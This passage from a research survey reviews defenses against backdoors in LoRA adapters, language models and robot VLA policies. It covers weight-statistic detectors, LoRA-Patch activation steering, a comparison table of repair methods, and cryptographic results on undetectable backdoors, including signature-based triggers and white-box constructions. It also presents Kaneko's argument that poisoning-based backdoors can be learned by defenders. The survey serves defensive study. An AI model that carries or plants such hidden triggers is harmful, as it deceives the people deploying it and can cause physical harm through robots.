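Lelle's other test measures how unevenly the size of the adapter's weights varies from module to module, without running the model. It separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but did little better than chance on a 7-billion-parameter one. A threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. To calibrate the test, a robot owner would therefore need known clean and poisoned adapters for the same base model and rank.

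*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the suspect adapter in place and corrects the model's internal activations while the model runs. It is designed for backdoors that make a chatbot answer harmful requests. It finds a "refusal direction" for the trusted base model and another for the model with the adapter by comparing each model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. It then steers the activations in the last eight layers mainly towards the base model's refusal direction.

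This lowered the average ASR on three language models from 74–78% to 39–50%, but also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by one to two percentage points. Part of the improvement may not come from disabling the backdoor, because a model steered towards refusal would probably reject more harmful requests anyway. The method is also a poor fit for a VLA policy, which produces movements and usually has no way to refuse. It might help with a planner, but an instruction to put a knife on a sofa may not look harmful.

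The table compares what each method requires. It includes the self-distillation repair from *TMT*, which trains a policy to ignore a trigger the defender already knows.

| Method | Trusted original | Clean data | Knowledge of the attack | Tested on a robot policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module resets (Zhou and colleagues) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, in simulation |
| Perturb-Select-Restore (Liu and colleagues) | Original projector | 256 examples | That the backdoor is in the projector | No |
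| OrthoPurify (Yang and colleagues) | Original weights | 64 examples | None | No |
| Behavioural test (Lelle) | Base model and adapters for calibration | Test prompts | Phrases like the trigger help | No |
| Weight statistic (Lelle) | Adapters for calibration | None | None | No |
| LoRA-Patch (Huo and colleagues) | Base model | Small sets of prompts | That the backdoor bypasses refusals | No |
| Self-distillation (*TMT*) | None | Matching scenes with and without the trigger | The trigger | Yes, in simulation |

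### Can a backdoor be undetectable?

Better detectors would help, but there is a theoretical limit to what any detector can guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues compare an honest training procedure, which produces a classifier $h$, with a malicious one, which produces a backdoored classifier $\tilde{h}$ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input slightly so that the backdoored classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ satisfies

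$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde{h})=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big|\le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

The left side is the difference between how often the test flags backdoored models and how often it flags clean ones. The right side shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $n$, the security parameter, which acts like a key length. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially in $n$.

They prove two main results, which give the tester different levels of access.

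If a tester can only try inputs and observe the outputs, an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The altered model checks whether an input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. Without the attacker's signing key, a tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The backdoor can also survive further training by gradient descent.

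**White-box undetectability** means that even a tester who can read every weight and the training data cannot feasibly detect the backdoor. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, this is a stronger guarantee than black-box undetectability because such a tester can also run every black-box test. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for certain simple models, including random Fourier features, a method that trains a classifier on randomly chosen features of the input. The attacker follows the prescribed training exactly but replaces the random numbers with others that only look random. Telling them apart would require an efficient solution to Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar result for networks with one hidden layer relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis.

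If these assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can reliably tell backdoored models from clean ones for every training method, because such a scanner would in effect break the cryptography. The theorem doesn't rule out scanners that catch particular backdoors, or repairs that work without detecting anything. OrthoPurify attempts such a repair, and when Yang and colleagues applied it to models without a backdoor, the models largely kept their clean performance.

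The white-box proof doesn't extend easily to a robot policy. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The attacker knows from that distribution what an honest model should look like, but nobody has a comparable description of the weights of a trained VLA policy. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern networks and reports that weight-based defenses failed in its experiments, but it has no proof of full white-box undetectability because it also lacks such a description.

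*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a backdoor that no test can detect, however much computing power the tester has. It also discusses an earlier construction for neural networks and language models that uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of hiding how a program works. In that construction, even models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated programs, which ordinary robot policies do not.

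The published robot attacks train the model to respond to a trigger such as a mug, a phrase or a joint position, but they aren't designed to make its weights indistinguishable from those of an honestly trained model. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would generally not meet their definition of undetectable. The success of runtime detectors doesn't show that these backdoors can be found before use, because those detectors operate on inputs that contain the trigger, which someone checking a checkpoint usually doesn't have. Whether a tester without the trigger could find these backdoors in the weights is largely an open experimental question.

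Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a result that favours the defender. It concerns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and it assumes that this rule enters training only through the labels of the examples. Let $S$ be the attacker's labelled examples and let $B$ check whether the backdoor activates. The backdoored model then gives a classifier for triggers:

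$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$$

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker, drawn from the same distribution, can run the same training and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it by training on them either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with triggers based on sequences of numbers. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the sequence, the attacker's models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all the positions, neither side's models did better than guessing.

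The result may also apply to a robot backdoor trained with the joint objective, since it covers attackers who control the training. But it doesn't show how to detect a backdoor, and it assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger. A robot's owner is unlikely to have any until the backdoor has caused an incident.
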